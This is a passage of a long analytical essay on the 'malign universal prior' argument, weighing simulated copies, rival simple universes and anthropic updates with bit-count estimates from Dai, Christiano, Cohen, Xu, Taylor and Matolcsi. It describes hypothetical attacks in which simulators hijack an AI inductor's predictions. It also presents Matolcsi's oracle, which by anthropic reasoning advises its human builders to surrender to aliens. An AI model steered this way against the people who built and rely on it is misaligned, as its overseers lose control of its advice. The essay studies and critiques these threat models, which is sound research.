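| $2^{41}$ | copies, about 2 million to 1 | original, 30 to 1 |
| $2^{45}$ | copies, about 34 million to 1 | original, 16 to 1 |
| $2^{50}$ | copies, about a billion to 1 | about even |
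| $2^{60}$ | copies, about a trillion to 1 | copies, about 1,000 to 1 |

Going from one copy to a trillion hardly changes the right-hand column. The number of copies matters only when raw addresses supply most of their weight, which in this example takes more than $2^{45}$ copies. The copies match the original's weight at about $2^{50}$, when they occupy roughly one in a billion of Adversaria's places. A trillion is far too few, but a civilisation that has colonised its universe might make enough copies for Dai's case to succeed.

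This is partly visible in Dai's own formula, where $K(\text{Ptr}_{Sim} \mid \dots)$ is the length of the *shortest* pointer to a copy. A trillion copies can't all have short pointers. Only about a billion programs are shorter than 30 bits, so at most about one copy in a thousand can have a pointer that short. This limit doesn't apply to the original, because it isn't one of the trillion copies. Dai's claim that a copy weighs about as much as the original therefore requires the original to be hard to point to as well. It could be, because Predictoria may be one of a trillion inhabited planets with nothing to distinguish it, and its pointer would then need about 40 bits just to specify which one. But Dai doesn't argue for this, and the large number of copies makes it no more likely.

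Wyeth makes the general point in reply to a reader who imagined a civilisation that promises to run trillions of simulations of somebody and reward the ones who cooperate. He says that such a civilisation need not have a high prior, and that running a trillion simulations certainly doesn't give it a trillion times the weight of running one. He is right if copies can be located by description, because one copy then has nearly all the weight that a trillion would, unless the copies take up a noticeable share of their universe. If they could be located only by raw address, a trillion copies would have a trillion times the weight of one.

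An older mailing-list discussion may explain why the multiplication seems natural. David Barrett-Lennard asked why running a program several times should change its weight. Finney answered by imagining that every possible program tape runs at once, so that a program 20 bits shorter than another runs $2^{20}$ times as often. On this picture, weight is a count of runs. But Finney's runs are spread over all possible tapes, while the Adversarians' trillion copies exist within every run of a single program. Running more copies adds possible targets for the pointers, but it doesn't make that program turn up on more tapes.

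George Levy, replying to Finney, called the actual number of copies meaningless and proposed to measure an experience by how likely it is to follow from the one before. His example was the novel *Digital Fortress*, which is more accessible to somebody who has read *The Da Vinci Code*, by the same author, however many copies the publisher has printed. This fits the Predictorians' problem quite well, because they want to know how likely a shipwreck is given everything they have seen. But Levy doesn't say where that likelihood comes from. If the Predictorians take it from $M$, the copies matter again, because every program that prints the past observations contributes to the prediction of the next one.

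In *Algorithmic idealism*, the physicist Markus Müller (2024) makes "what should I believe I will observe next?" the basic question of physics and answers it with algorithmic information theory. One result is that nobody should bet on being a Boltzmann brain, a brain that forms by chance out of random fluctuations, with false memories, no matter how many of them the universe contains. Boltzmann brains are easy to dismiss because their experiences would normally become disordered a moment later, and a simple rule that fits an orderly past doesn't predict that disorder. The Adversarians' copies are a harder case, since an orderly universe produces them and their experiences stay orderly until somebody intervenes.

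### What decides the comparison instead

If the number of copies matters so little, other quantities have to settle the question, and some of them may favour Dai. One is the 20 extra bits for Adversaria's starting conditions. In terms of his convergence premise, these bits mean that civilisations like Adversaria have about a millionth of the combined weight of civilisations like Predictoria. If nearly every Predictoria became an Adversaria, there would be no extra bits. The copies would then outweigh the original by about 33,000 to 1 ($2^{-35}$ against $2^{-50}$), and would still outweigh it if each Adversaria ran only one. With the other figures unchanged, the break-even point is 15 extra bits, which means that about one Predictoria in 33,000 becomes an Adversaria. Dai expected the number of copies to make up for any shortfall in convergence. It can't do so when a description picks out the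 copy, and each bit of the shortfall then halves the copies' weight.

The comparison also depends on how the Adversarians divide their simulation sites among worlds. The example assumed that every site contains Predictoria. If the sites were shared equally among a thousand different worlds, only one in a thousand would match the Predictorians' observations, and the original's lead would grow from 31 to 1 to about 31,000 to 1. A thousand Adversarias that each divided their sites this way would together make up the loss, which is why Dai has to state his premise in terms of combined weights. But a single rival gains nothing by simulating everything. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, argues that theories that postulate ever larger worlds eventually lose all predictive power unless they also specify where the observer is. An Adversaria that ran every possible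 world would simulate Predictoria, but the pointer would then have to contain nearly all the information needed to describe Predictoria.

The remaining quantities are the two description lengths, 50 bits and 35 bits, and the example is most sensitive to these. If the description of "a simulation site" were six bits shorter, the copies would outweigh the original by about 2 to 1; if it were six bits longer, the original would outweigh the copies by about 680 to 1. Six bits is less than one character of ordinary text. Finney worried that which of two things has more weight can depend on the choice of universal machine, and that nothing in the theory of computation picks out one machine as the right one. A different choice could easily reverse a margin of five or six bits. Dai has shown that a simulator need not add anything to the description length, which defeats the simplest version of Wyeth's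 objection. To show that the copies outweigh the original, he would also need to show that finding them takes fewer bits.

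## The case that a simpler rival universe gives the shorter explanation

In Dai's argument, the Adversarians build their copies wherever they like, and the pointer has to be long enough to locate one. In Christiano's malign prior argument, which is nine years older, the simulators shorten the pointer themselves. They work out where a short program would read data from their universe and put Predictoria's observations there. The laws of their universe can be quite different from Predictoria's, and they don't need many copies.

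Christiano imagined that in 2020 somebody builds a camera for an AI, feeds the recording to an inductor that uses $M$, and makes economically important decisions based on its predictions. If the camera is in Predictoria, baseline physics explains the recording, but the pointer is long because it has to both find the camera and specify how the hardware turns light into bits. A shorter program is therefore possible, although this doesn't show that one exists.

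### How a civilisation gets into the prior

The argument starts from a universe that takes very few bits to specify. Christiano expects that a Turing machine with two to four internal states, whose table of instructions fits on a few lines, could run a universe rich enough for life. Living things evolve there, spread, and eventually control most of it. As in Dai's count, these living things add nothing to the length of the program.

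Eventually they complete their physics. They write their laws down in many formal languages and find some in which the laws are very short. They know that a universal prior based on one of those languages gives their universe a lot of weight, so anyone who uses such a prior is partly relying on what happens there. Some of them may want to exploit this. Christiano's argument doesn't require all of them to try. If one civilisation in a thousand would, singling out one that does adds about ten bits to the explanation.

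The inhabitants next need an output channel, which is a place in their universe and a way of reading bits from it. This is the pointer from their point of view. They can't observe which channel a program uses, but they can list the possible ones and rank them by length. Suppose their universe is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change by the same local rule, and that it starts with a single live cell. A very short program reads that cell over and over. The inhabitants can take control of a few such places and leave the rest of their universe alone.

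They also have to decide what to write, so they simulate other universes, look for inductors whose predictions guide important decisions, choose one, and compute the data it has received so far. If they choose the inductor that receives data from Predictoria's camera, a program that runs their universe and reads the right channel will output the camera's recording, so the inductor has no grounds for discarding that program.

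Christiano thinks that further data will tend to favour these programs. Let $q$ be the true distribution of the data that important inductors receive. If we score predictors by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, none does better than $q$ on average. A civilisation that draws its broadcasts from $q$ should therefore predict at least as well as other programs, on average over all the inductors it might target. This may not hold for Predictoria in particular. The argument also applies only to civilisations that already control everything their program prints.

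At the pivotal moment, the rival civilisation writes something that the camera would not have recorded. The inductor will discard the civilisation's program as soon as the real recording differs, but by then it has made the prediction the civilisation wanted and somebody has acted on it. Some civilisations may never deviate from the recording, and those are just good predictors.

Christiano guessed that such civilisations have more than a millionth, or at least a billionth, of the weight of all programs that do anything interesting, which amounts to a penalty of at most 20 to 30 bits. He thought that few explanations of a camera's recording could match that, and that these civilisations probably make up the largest part of the prior whenever somebody uses it for an important decision.

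In this version the inductor's data come from a broadcast rather than from inside a copy. The rivals still have to simulate Predictoria to know what to broadcast, and an inhabitant who follows $M$ will expect the same departures from physics as before. But because the program picks out a record rather than a person, she would need a further step to conclude that she herself is in the simulation, even if the program had nearly all the weight.

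### A universe on a 22-state machine

Christiano later admitted that his original post was unclear and that most people gave up on it. He tried again with a story told from inside the rival universe, though he said the story was not particularly realistic.

The inhabitants discover that a Turing machine with 22 states reproduces their entire physics. They don't regard Turing machines as deep or natural, but they have simulated astronomical numbers of civilisations and know that perhaps one in a million defines its universal prior with something equivalent. Their physics therefore looks like something that would carry great weight in another civilisation's prior. They can't be sure, since other simple structures would give rise to the same physics, but they think trying to influence that prior is worth a tiny fraction of their resources. They could also decide at random whether to try, and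 if they try with a probability of 1%, they lose only about 7 bits.

The rival civilisation spends billions of years studying which inductors exist, which priors these use and how their sensors are connected. It then runs high-energy experiments that produce interactions never seen before, arranges star-sized clumps of matter into patterns, holds a field at chosen values at one special spot, and installs vast numbers of cameras. Each project would put the right bits into some of the possible channels, though the civilisation never finds out whether any of them worked.

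Many channels are beyond the inhabitants' control. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* considers a program that reads a cell from the very first tick, so it prints a long record before anything is alive. Xu answers that the honest program has the same problem, because it can't start reading until the camera exists. Another channel might read a cell at every tick, far too fast for anyone to compute Predictoria's next observation in between, but the inhabitants could compute the whole record first and broadcast it later. If their physics doesn't let them change a cell that quickly, they have to use the simplest channel they can control.

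### The premise everything rests on

In a 2018 LessWrong post, Vlad Mikulik reduced the story to the one premise the argument needs: for some sequences, a program that simulates a reasoner who decides to predict the sequence is shorter than the sequence's intended generator. The intended generator is the explanation we would naturally give, which for a camera's data is the universe the camera belongs to and a pointer to the camera. If the premise is true of a sequence, the program that simulates the reasoner supplies most of that sequence's weight.

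Mikulik gives three grounds for this premise. First, $M$ does not penalise running time, so the reasoner can search through enormous numbers of civilisations. Second, a reasoner can take fewer bits to specify than a complicated sequence. Third, among all possible reasoners there is probably one whose goals this sequence would serve. Together these grounds make it likely that *some* sequences are affected, though Mikulik doubted that most are. Christiano goes further and thinks the premise holds for ordinary camera recordings whenever somebody uses them to make an important decision.

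One critic of Mikulik's post objected that a deceiver must know a particular recording to mislead an inductor about it. A program that contains the deceiver would then seem to need everything in the intended generator, plus the deceiver.

### The anthropic update

Christiano answers that the program only has to specify a civilisation, which then picks a recording at random from those worth influencing. If one recording in a quadrillion is worth influencing, choosing only from those takes about 50 fewer bits than choosing from all recordings. This saving is the anthropic update, and it comes from the rivals' assumption that somebody is using their output for an important prediction. The intended generator gets no such saving, because a camera whose footage guides a government is no easier to describe than one that films a wall.

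We can write this in the notation of the earlier sections. Let $\ell$ be the length of the baseline program for the camera's recording, including laws, starting conditions and pointer. Let $r$ be the bits needed for the rival universe and its output channel, $w$ the bits lost because only some civilisations would try this, and $g$ the bits gained from the anthropic update. Then

$$\text{baseline:}\quad \ell \qquad\qquad \text{rival:}\quad r + w + (\ell - g)$$

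The rivals also have to pick out Predictoria's camera, so $\ell$ appears on both sides, but they choose from fewer candidates. This assumes that they weigh the candidates roughly as $M$ does. The rival program is shorter if $g > r + w$, however simple Predictoria is. The rival universe doesn't have to be simpler than Predictoria, as long as it takes fewer bits than the anthropic update saves.

Wyeth makes nearly the same comparison. He reduces the question to whether Adversaria's laws are more complicated than a pointer to Predictoria's planet, or to its predictor, and notes that most of that pointer adds no length for the Adversarians because they care only about decision-makers. He couldn't tell which was longer, though he thought the pointer couldn't be much longer than the laws. Charlie Steiner has also compared the pointers on the two sides.

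Xu estimates most of these quantities. His rival universe is Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. Hobbyists who compete to write the shortest programs have produced versions of 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes in different languages. Xu uses the 6-byte version because the rivals can concentrate on inductors whose machine suits them.

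| Quantity | Xu's figure | In bits | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of the Game of Life | 6 bytes | 48 | length of an actual program |
| Starting pattern that leads to intelligent life | 8 bytes | 64 | guess |
| Output channel | 2 bytes | 16 | guess |
| Whole rival universe | 16 bytes (range 10 to 1,000) | 128 (80 to 8,000) | mostly guesses |
| Gain from targeting suitable universal machines | a million to a billion times | 20 to 30 | guess |
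| Gain from targeting important decisions | 1,000 times | 10 | guess |
| Information in the data about who is using the prior, and for what | at least a megabyte | 8 million | guess |

The 8 bytes hold one bit for each cell of an eight-by-eight square. The smallest known pattern that grows forever has 10 cells, and a variant of the game has a self-replicating pattern with 12 cells. But nobody knows whether a pattern that fits in such a square would lead to intelligent life. Xu says he is no expert on this and is "not sure" about the gain from choosing machines.

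On these figures the rival program is about 100 bits too long. It needs $r = 128$, and a further 10 bits if one civilisation in a thousand tries, whereas the two gains add up to only 30 or 40. But Xu's two gains compare important uses of a suitable prior with other uses of a universal prior, and most recordings in most universes don't go to an inductor, because the places where a program might read bits are mostly vacuum or dust. If the recordings that reach any such inductor make up less than about one part in $10^{30}$ of the total by weight, which is quite conceivable, their rarity supplies the missing 100 bits. At the top of Xu's range, though, the rival universe takes 8,000 bits, and we can't safely assume that rarity makes up the difference. The uncertainty about the length of the rival universe is far larger than the gains he lists.

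Xu's megabyte is in effect an estimate of the whole anthropic update. An inductor's observations would include evidence that somebody is using the universal prior, on a particular machine, for an important decision, and Xu thinks it reasonable to put this evidence at a million bytes. Only programs at least that long would survive, and a rival universe would use at most 1,000 of those bytes. If this is right, $g$ is 8 million bits and the rivals win easily.

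The megabyte estimate probably isn't right, because a megabyte of data can have much less than a megabyte of complexity. The update also can't save more bits than the baseline program contains, since choosing from even the shortest list can't take fewer than zero bits. A 1,000-bit pointer is enough to number $10^{301}$ places, so the baseline program approaches 8 million bits only if it has to specify something much larger than an address, such as one branch of a splitting universe. Xu acknowledges that this part of the reasoning may be backwards.

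One critic objected that neither the rivals nor the honest program seems to gain from the choice of machine, because both describe Predictoria in the same language. He dropped the objection after an exchange with Christiano. The rivals need as long a description as anyone to specify Predictoria, but they know they are looking for someone there who uses that language, which narrows the search within Predictoria. Xu suggests a way to remove this advantage. The Predictorians could let precise details of their own history determine which universal machine they use, so that anyone who wanted to know it in advance would have to simulate that history exactly, though a rival with enough computing power could still do so.

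### Cohen's objection

Michael Cohen, whose criticism prompted the 22-state story, denies that the inhabitants could ever find the output channel. He pictures a program as a Turing machine with work tapes, on which the rival universe runs, and an output tape that the machine can write on but never read. What the machine writes there doesn't affect the work tapes, so the inhabitants can't learn about it by experiment. And for every machine that writes a 1 in a given situation, an equally probable machine writes a 0.

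In Cohen's example, the machine has two work tapes, an input tape and ten internal states, which makes 80 situations. In each one it might write 0, 1 or nothing, so there are $3^{80}$ possible output rules. Even inhabitants who know everything else about their machine have about 127 bits of uncertainty left. However intelligent they are, they can do no better than the true prior over output rules. Cohen also doubts that special-looking places are worth controlling. If a simple spot produced the output, a simpler machine could have printed the same thing, so the inhabitants should expect their output to reflect the most complicated features of their world. They couldn't change those features in an isolated place while everyone else carried on as usual.

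He adds that if the inhabitants believe their universe is running because its output has matched somebody's data so far, their sensible policy is to carry on as before. A deliberate error would end the simulation. A faction that wanted to risk everybody's existence on one well-timed false prediction would have trouble finding supporters.

Christiano agrees that the inhabitants don't know their output rule, but replies that this ignorance counts equally against the honest explanation. The people who built Predictoria's camera knew nothing about output rules either, and only a tiny fraction of rules happen to read off exactly what the camera records. If Predictoria's physics were the Game of Life, the recording would be magnetised spots on a moving hard drive, spread over a huge and shifting collection of cells, and a program would need a lot of extra code to read it. A civilisation that is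 trying to help can write the same bits to a single cell, one per tick. Christiano challenges Cohen to find any plausible rule for reading the camera that isn't longer than some rule the civilisation could exploit.

The symmetry between 0 and 1 also weakens the argument less than it seems to. Suppose the inhabitants encode the recording in pulses of light, using one frequency for 1 and another for 0, and then add the false prediction. A program that reads the frequencies the wrong way round prints the whole recording inverted, so the inductor has already discarded it for failing to match the data. A wrong guess about the encoding therefore reduces the rivals' weight, but it never makes them push the prediction in the opposite direction to the one they intend. They also live in every machine that contains their universe, whatever its output rule, and can prepare for many rules at once.

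The simulators' programs can lose some weight and still dominate. If they outweigh the honest program by 1,000 to 1, they have 99.9% of the total weight. If the simulators act in only half the cases, the odds fall to 500 to 1, and their programs still have 99.8%.

Christiano answers the worry about ending the simulation by saying that nobody is running these programs. The universal prior is a mathematical object that people reason about, and an inductor's conclusions about a civilisation don't keep it in existence. He also supposes that the channel prints nothing until the inhabitants start using it, so they have no run of past success to protect. But this raises the question of why the inhabitants should care about decisions that rest on somebody's reasoning about them. Christiano thinks this would be the main point of disagreement for many people.

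### Writing the update without the civilisation

Cohen's more damaging objection grants that the anthropic update is as powerful as Christiano says. A program could make it without any civilisation. It would sample from the universal prior, keep only recordings that somebody uses for an important decision, and print one. If stating that procedure takes $d$ bits, the three programs compare as follows:

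$$\text{baseline:}\quad \ell \qquad \text{rival:}\quad r + w + (\ell - g) \qquad \text{direct:}\quad d + (\ell - g)$$

The anthropic update gives the rivals no advantage over the direct program, so the comparison depends only on whether $r + w$ is less than $d$. If the direct program is the shortest, an inductor should go on expecting ordinary physics in Predictoria, because that program is only a shorter way to specify Predictoria and contains nobody who wants to mislead anyone.

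Christiano had expected this competitor. He thought that specifying the universal prior inside a program would take far more bits than specifying a universe with life in it, since even a simple interpreter is more complicated than the simplest rich universes. Cohen answered that the inhabitants also need some description of the prior. Computation arises by itself in their universes, and he thought a procedure like the direct update should arise there about as readily as beings who decide to carry it out.

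He then gave rough estimates, with wide ranges for what he might say after an hour's thought. He allowed 18 bits for the beings to evolve, 18 for an output channel that has printed nothing before they are ready, 40 for a correct guess about the channel, 15 for the decision to broadcast the updated prior and 5 for the decision to deviate. The total is 96 bits, against 30 for the direct program. The 66-bit difference gives the direct program about $7 \times 10^{19}$ times as much weight.

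Christiano objected to how Cohen had divided up the complexity penalty. He argued that if the direct program can search many universes for important predictions, the rivals' program should be able to search too. It could look for a pattern that only a civilisation trying to attract attention would make, and he found it hard to imagine that such a pattern would take more bits to describe than an important prediction. He also thought it surprisingly pessimistic, though not indefensible, to assign 20 bits to the two decisions, since that means only about one civilisation in a million would try.

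Cohen accepted that such a search would save the rivals a lot. His first impression was that the descriptions of a signal and of an important prediction differ in length by at most 8 to 15 bits. He asked Christiano why he thought the signal was so much simpler, and the discussion ends there.

By then the two were much less than 66 bits apart. Suppose the search for a signal takes 15 bits and the direct program 30. If one civilisation in a million tries, the rivals' program takes 35 bits and gets 32 times less weight than the direct program. If one in a thousand tries, it takes 25 bits and gets 32 times more. Both had only intuition to decide between these cases. Christiano had made much the same point under Mikulik's post, saying that everything depends on the additive constants.

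### Wyeth's list of demands

Years later, in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth listed what would have to be true for the argument to work. He makes six demands on Adversaria:

- It has to be computationally simple.
- Intelligent life has to evolve there. If the program had to describe intelligence outright, it would be simpler to point to the predictor in Predictoria.
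- Life probably has to evolve fairly quickly, because a pointer to a very late time may be long. (Wyeth credits Abram Demski with noticing this.)
- Its inhabitants have to care very much about acausal influence over other mathematically possible universes.
- They need a large amount of computing power for their simulations.
- They may have to coordinate with other civilisations that are attempting the same thing, though none of them can compute the universal prior and they may find it hard to reason about one another.

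Wyeth sets two conditions for Predictoria. It has to be computable and preferably simple, since otherwise the Adversarians would need far more simulations to include it. Its inhabitants also have to be able to reason about Adversaria, which they could presumably do only approximately. Even if all eight conditions hold, he thinks Adversaria starts with no great advantage over the alternatives and loses weight as time passes.

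A reader replied that the list of requirements can be shortened, because simplicity, evolution, speed and computing power matter only insofar as the rivals need about as many resources as their target, weighted by prior probability. If the target's prior overrates the rivals' universe by a factor of about ten, they have enough to make a tempting offer. The only other requirements would be that some of the rivals follow a suitable decision theory and have a better prior than their target. But saying that a prior overrates a universe requires a correct prior for comparison, and the reader doesn't supply one.

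Some of the demands can be relaxed. $r$ only has to be small enough relative to $g$ and $d$, so Adversaria doesn't have to be simple in any absolute sense. Xu similarly calls the argument closer to an existence claim than to a claim about all universes. One civilisation with a short enough program is enough, no matter how many others are too complicated or uninterested.

Speed matters less than Wyeth suggests. Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, such as "ten to the power of a hundred", so the program needs only a few bits to specify a very late time to start reading. It could also wait for a trigger, such as a certain cell displaying the first thousand binary digits of pi, which would essentially never happen by chance. The inhabitants could then take as long as they liked. A trigger like this only describes a pattern, whereas Wyeth thought that simple fixes for the timing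 would have to describe intelligence outright. The trigger does add some bits to the program, and the inhabitants have to guess what it is.

The argument is harder to make without evolution. Mikulik expected that reasoners would distort the prior for some sequences even if they were described outright, because some sequences are so complicated that describing a reasoner is shorter than describing the sequence directly. That may be true of exotic sequences, but Wyeth's objection seems right for a recording made in a universe with fairly simple laws, and Cohen's direct program strengthens it.

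The motive can be weak, because a civilisation that gives the project a tiny share of its resources, or attempts it with a probability of 1%, adds only a few bits to the explanation. But it does need some motive, and Mikulik's main doubt was that hardly anybody would make decisions with the true universal prior, so the rivals may have nobody to influence. The rivals can't compute the prior either, and nostalgebraist wonders in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* what it would mean for them to search for its users.

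A rival civilisation in a simpler universe still needs a lot of computing power, but for a different purpose from Dai's Adversarians. It has to find its targets and simulate their histories closely enough to match every bit. It doesn't have to fill its universe with copies, because one accurate record per target is enough, as long as it puts the record where a short program will find it. Coordination matters only if several civilisations with comparable weight want different things from the same decision and might cancel one another out.

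The argument also doesn't need Predictoria to be simple, at least as far as the weights are concerned. If random events in its history add a thousand bits to the baseline program, they add the same number to the rivals, which have to get those events right too, either by luck or by broadcasting every possible history on a separate channel. The ratio between the programs' weights stays the same, although broadcasting every history would take an impossible amount of computing.

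A long review under Xu's post extends the argument beyond reasoners who use the universal prior. On this view, it applies to any reasoner that prefers simple hypotheses, judges them by how well they account for its own observations in particular, and is intelligent enough to work out what sorts of civilisation simple universes tend to produce. Such a reasoner has to explain why it is at the centre of an important decision and not in a cloud of dust, and a simulator who cares about important decisions would explain that.

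Whether the last requirement matters, that the Predictorians can reason about Adversaria, depends on who is making the prediction. $M$ takes account of every program, so Adversaria can distort its predictions even if nobody in Predictoria has ever thought of such a place. But the Predictorians can't use $M$, so Wyeth's original objection still applies to them. The Adversarians can't steer anyone who doesn't know what the Adversarians want.

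## The case from numbers of copies alone

Dai and Christiano both compare the lengths of programs, but nobody knows those lengths well enough to settle the comparison. A simpler version of the inference leaves them out. If most of the beings who see exactly what an observer sees are copies made by somebody else, then the observer is probably one of the copies. This argument requires only a large number of copies and a rule for dividing credence among them.

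### Simulation warfare and zoos

The AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor described an attack of this kind in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, written by June 2017. In her example, people feed an inductor a string of bits from a sensor. The next bits will be what a human says after spending the coming year thinking in a sealed room. If the inductor predicts them well, its owners get the results of that year's thought without waiting. An inductor that uses $M$ is open to Christiano's argument because it can't make the anthropic update on its own. One possible repair is naturalised induction, in which the reasoner treats itself as a physical part of the world it predicts. Such a reasoner could make the update as well as any rival.

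Taylor thinks the repair allows a different attack, which she calls simulation warfare. Alien civilisations guess what string the humans' sensor might have produced. They build many naturalised inductors, feed each of them the guessed string, and then add a message that would let the aliens take over the humans' system if the humans' inductor predicted it. The humans' inductor can't determine from its string which of the inductors with that string it is. If 999 in every 1,000 of them go on to receive the aliens' message, it will assign the message a probability of 99.9%.

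The aliens have to guess the string well. If they can narrow it down only to $2^{50}$ equally likely candidates, a trillion inductors give them about one chance in a thousand of matching it. Whether these odds protect the humans depends on whether the inductor should count only exact matches.

The humans might also hope that an inductor could discount simulations as "not real", so Taylor replaces the simulations with zoos. These are physical planets, much like Dai's reconstructions, where nanobots influence what the human in the room says. She thinks a powerful civilisation could easily spare some galaxies for this, because the universe has many. Most physical Earths would then be zoos, and on most of them the inductor would receive bits that aliens had chosen. Godfrey-Smith's doubt that software could have experiences does not apply to zoos, because the people in them have ordinary brains.

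A reader of Taylor's post thought the inductor would be reasoning correctly. He argued that people who think it likely that aliens have copied them, and that the copies will see something completely different in the next hour, should seriously consider that they aren't on Earth. He added that they should still act as if they were on Earth if their choices there matter much more, but that is a separate question from what they should expect to see.

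### The oracle and the border dispute

In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case*, Matolcsi gives a similar example involving a single decision. Humanity has built a superintelligent oracle that always honestly tries to predict the most likely observable outcome of a decision. Neighbouring aliens demand territory. The humans ask the oracle how likely their President is to approve, ten years from now, of how they handled the crisis if they go to war, and how likely if they give in.

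The humans would win by any ordinary calculation, and the demands are heavy and unjust, so war looks better than giving in. But the oracle then considers Bostrom's simulation argument. A simulation that contains only the oracle and its observations would take very little computing power, and somebody could run millions of them for every real crisis. The oracle concludes that it is probably in one. It has never seen the simulators intervene, but they may be waiting until it has answered.

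The oracle next asks why anyone would run such a simulation. One natural reason is to make oracles in base reality, the level that nobody simulates, reason exactly as it is reasoning now. To work out what the simulators want, it considers which civilisations are likely to exist and which of them would try this. Human values turn out to be unusual and the aliens' values more common, so the simulators probably favour the aliens, and will show the oracle a disapproving President if it recommends war and an approving one if it recommends giving in. The oracle therefore advises the humans to give in.

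Matolcsi calls this "classic anthropic capture", a term from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, where it is a way for people to control an AI. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, explains that an AI that thinks it might be in a simulation tries to behave in ways the simulators would reward. In Matolcsi's story, the same reasoning gives control to whichever simulators the oracle considers most likely, and the humans who built the oracle have no say in who these are.

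The oracle doesn't need to know much about the simulators' values if it is confident enough that they exist. Let $s$ be its probability that it is in a simulation whose makers will intervene in this way, and let $a$ be the share of those makers who favour the aliens. Suppose that without interference the President would approve of war with probability 0.9 and of giving in with probability 0.2. (These numbers are invented.) The oracle's forecasts are

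$$\text{war:}\quad 0.9(1-s) + s(1-a) \qquad\qquad \text{giving in:}\quad 0.2(1-s) + sa$$

At $s = 0.99$, giving in is the better choice once $a$ exceeds about 50.4%. At $s = 0.5$, $a$ has to exceed 85%. If $s$ is below about 41%, giving in is not the better choice even if all the simulators favour the aliens. Wyeth was right that simulators with opposite aims create opposing incentives, but when $s$ is close to 1, a slight imbalance towards the aliens is enough to favour giving in. Simulators may also agree about some things. Matolcsi suggests that every possible simulator would like humanity to hand power to an AI that works out the simulators' values and serves them.

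However, $s$ must exclude simulations that nobody interferes with. A million research simulations don't change the oracle's forecast, because the President in them approves or disapproves as he would in reality. The oracle therefore needs to know why people run simulations as well as how many they run. One participant in the discussion of Matolcsi's post found the standard simulation argument "pretty strong" but had low confidence in this further step.

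### Whether Christiano's argument is a special case

Matolcsi believes his story contains everything essential in the malign prior argument. His simulators live in a large universe and run enough simulations to outnumber base reality. Christiano's simulators live in a simple universe and may run only one simulation, at a place that a short program would pick out. Otherwise, as far as Matolcsi can tell, the arguments are the same. He therefore thinks it hardly matters whether civilisations can arise in very simple Turing machines. If they can't, simulators in a universe like ours could run more simulations, and the oracle could make reasonable guesses about them without computing $M$.

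In both arguments, an agent adds up the weight of all the situations that match its observations so far, finds that most of it belongs to simulations, and predicts whatever the simulators want. But counting copies gives every copy the same weight, which is itself a choice of weighting. Under $M$, a trillion copies may weigh hardly more than one, as the numbered simulation sites in Dai's case showed. Simulators who fail to find an easily specified place in a simple universe can therefore make up for it by running more copies only if each extra copy adds its full weight.

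Wyeth replied that Matolcsi had found the correct generalisation. He welcomed it because it made clear to him that none of the essential steps in either version rested on reliable calculation. Intuitive estimates of Kolmogorov complexity are easily wrong, and without a theorem, the original argument was no stronger than the informal one. Wyeth didn't believe that such reasoning applied to people, oracles or Solomonoff induction.

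The counting version avoids estimates of complexity, but it needs estimates of how many simulations exist, why their makers run them and what those makers value. In the story, the oracle gets these estimates from its "vast predictive power". Nobody else has that power, so the story shows how an oracle could conclude that it is being simulated, but not that a real one would.

### The oracle, the farmer and the milkmaid

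When the planet changes hands, a poor farmer on the border asks the oracle why it has delivered him to his enemies. It explains that they are in a simulation. The farmer objects that nobody who only wanted to influence oracles would simulate his life in such detail, so they are more likely to be in base reality, or in a full simulation with some other purpose. The oracle replies that this would be valid if he existed outside the one sentence it has just heard from him.

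The oracle and the farmer can agree about everything the world contains and still be right to give different answers about whether they are simulated. Suppose that for every real crisis there are ten simulations of the whole population and a million simulations of the oracle alone. Only one of the 1,000,011 oracles is in base reality, and nearly all the others are in simulations with no farmer. There are eleven farmers, so each should think he has a one in eleven chance of being real. If nobody ran the ten full simulations, a farmer could be certain he was real.

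The farmer also knows that the oracle he is talking to isn't alone in a simulation, because he exists, but the oracle can't know this. Anybody else who relies on the oracle can rule out the same possibility, yet its forecast gives that possibility almost all the weight. An oracle that took the humans' existence for granted would avoid this mistake, but it could still believe that somebody was simulating all of them together. Matolcsi expects that simulating humanity on Earth would take fairly few resources compared with what a rival could gain by influencing the future of a whole universe.

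Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, uses the example of a milkmaid to make a similar point. Someone at the centre of events may find the simulation hypothesis convincing, but a milkmaid will wonder why the attackers would target her. If she does believe it, she may imagine a different kind of simulation. So even if the attack works on both an AI and its user, they may end up with different beliefs. Kosoy suspects that reasoners who treat themselves as part of the physical world would agree, though she hasn't proved it.

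The same holds in Predictoria. If the Adversarians simulate only the room where the government meets, a minister has reason to suspect that she is a copy, but a baker across town does not. If they simulate the whole planet, as Dai imagined, the baker has the same reason as the minister to suspect that he is a copy.

One person's credence can also change from hour to hour. Matolcsi assumes that simulators spend similar amounts of computing power on simulating the whole Earth and on simulating single minds at moments that interest them, and that people's thoughts about simulation interest them a good deal. If such thoughts take up one moment in a million in whole-Earth simulations and one in a hundred in single-mind simulations, someone having them is 10,000 times as likely to be in a single-mind simulation as in a whole-Earth one. As he wrote the post, Matolcsi thought he was probably in a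 temporary branch of a larger simulation, but on a beach he would put the chance of being in a single-mind simulation below 50%. He thinks this counts against relying on such probabilities, and prefers to weigh them by how much a decision matters.

### Sharing credence among identical observers

All these figures rely on Bostrom's principle of indifference, which sets people's credence that they are simulated equal to the simulated share of observers with the same experiences. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, defends a rule of this kind with an example. You are a scientist in a white room, about to press a red button. If you are real, pressing the button will create a billion simulated people with exactly your present experiences. If you are simulated, it will do nothing. Carlsmith says he would be uncomfortable believing that he was the real scientist, since a billion others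 would believe the same and be wrong.

The Adversarians' copies fit this example well, because they match the originals exactly until somebody intervenes. Taylor's inductors may not, since the aliens have to guess the string. But Carlsmith thinks that small differences hardly matter. He changes the example so that the scanner can't reproduce the random speckles of light in the scientist's visual field, and each simulated person sees different ones. A student then fixes the scanner so that it gets the speckles right, and leaves the scientist a note about it. It would be strange if reading it made her start to suspect that she was simulated.

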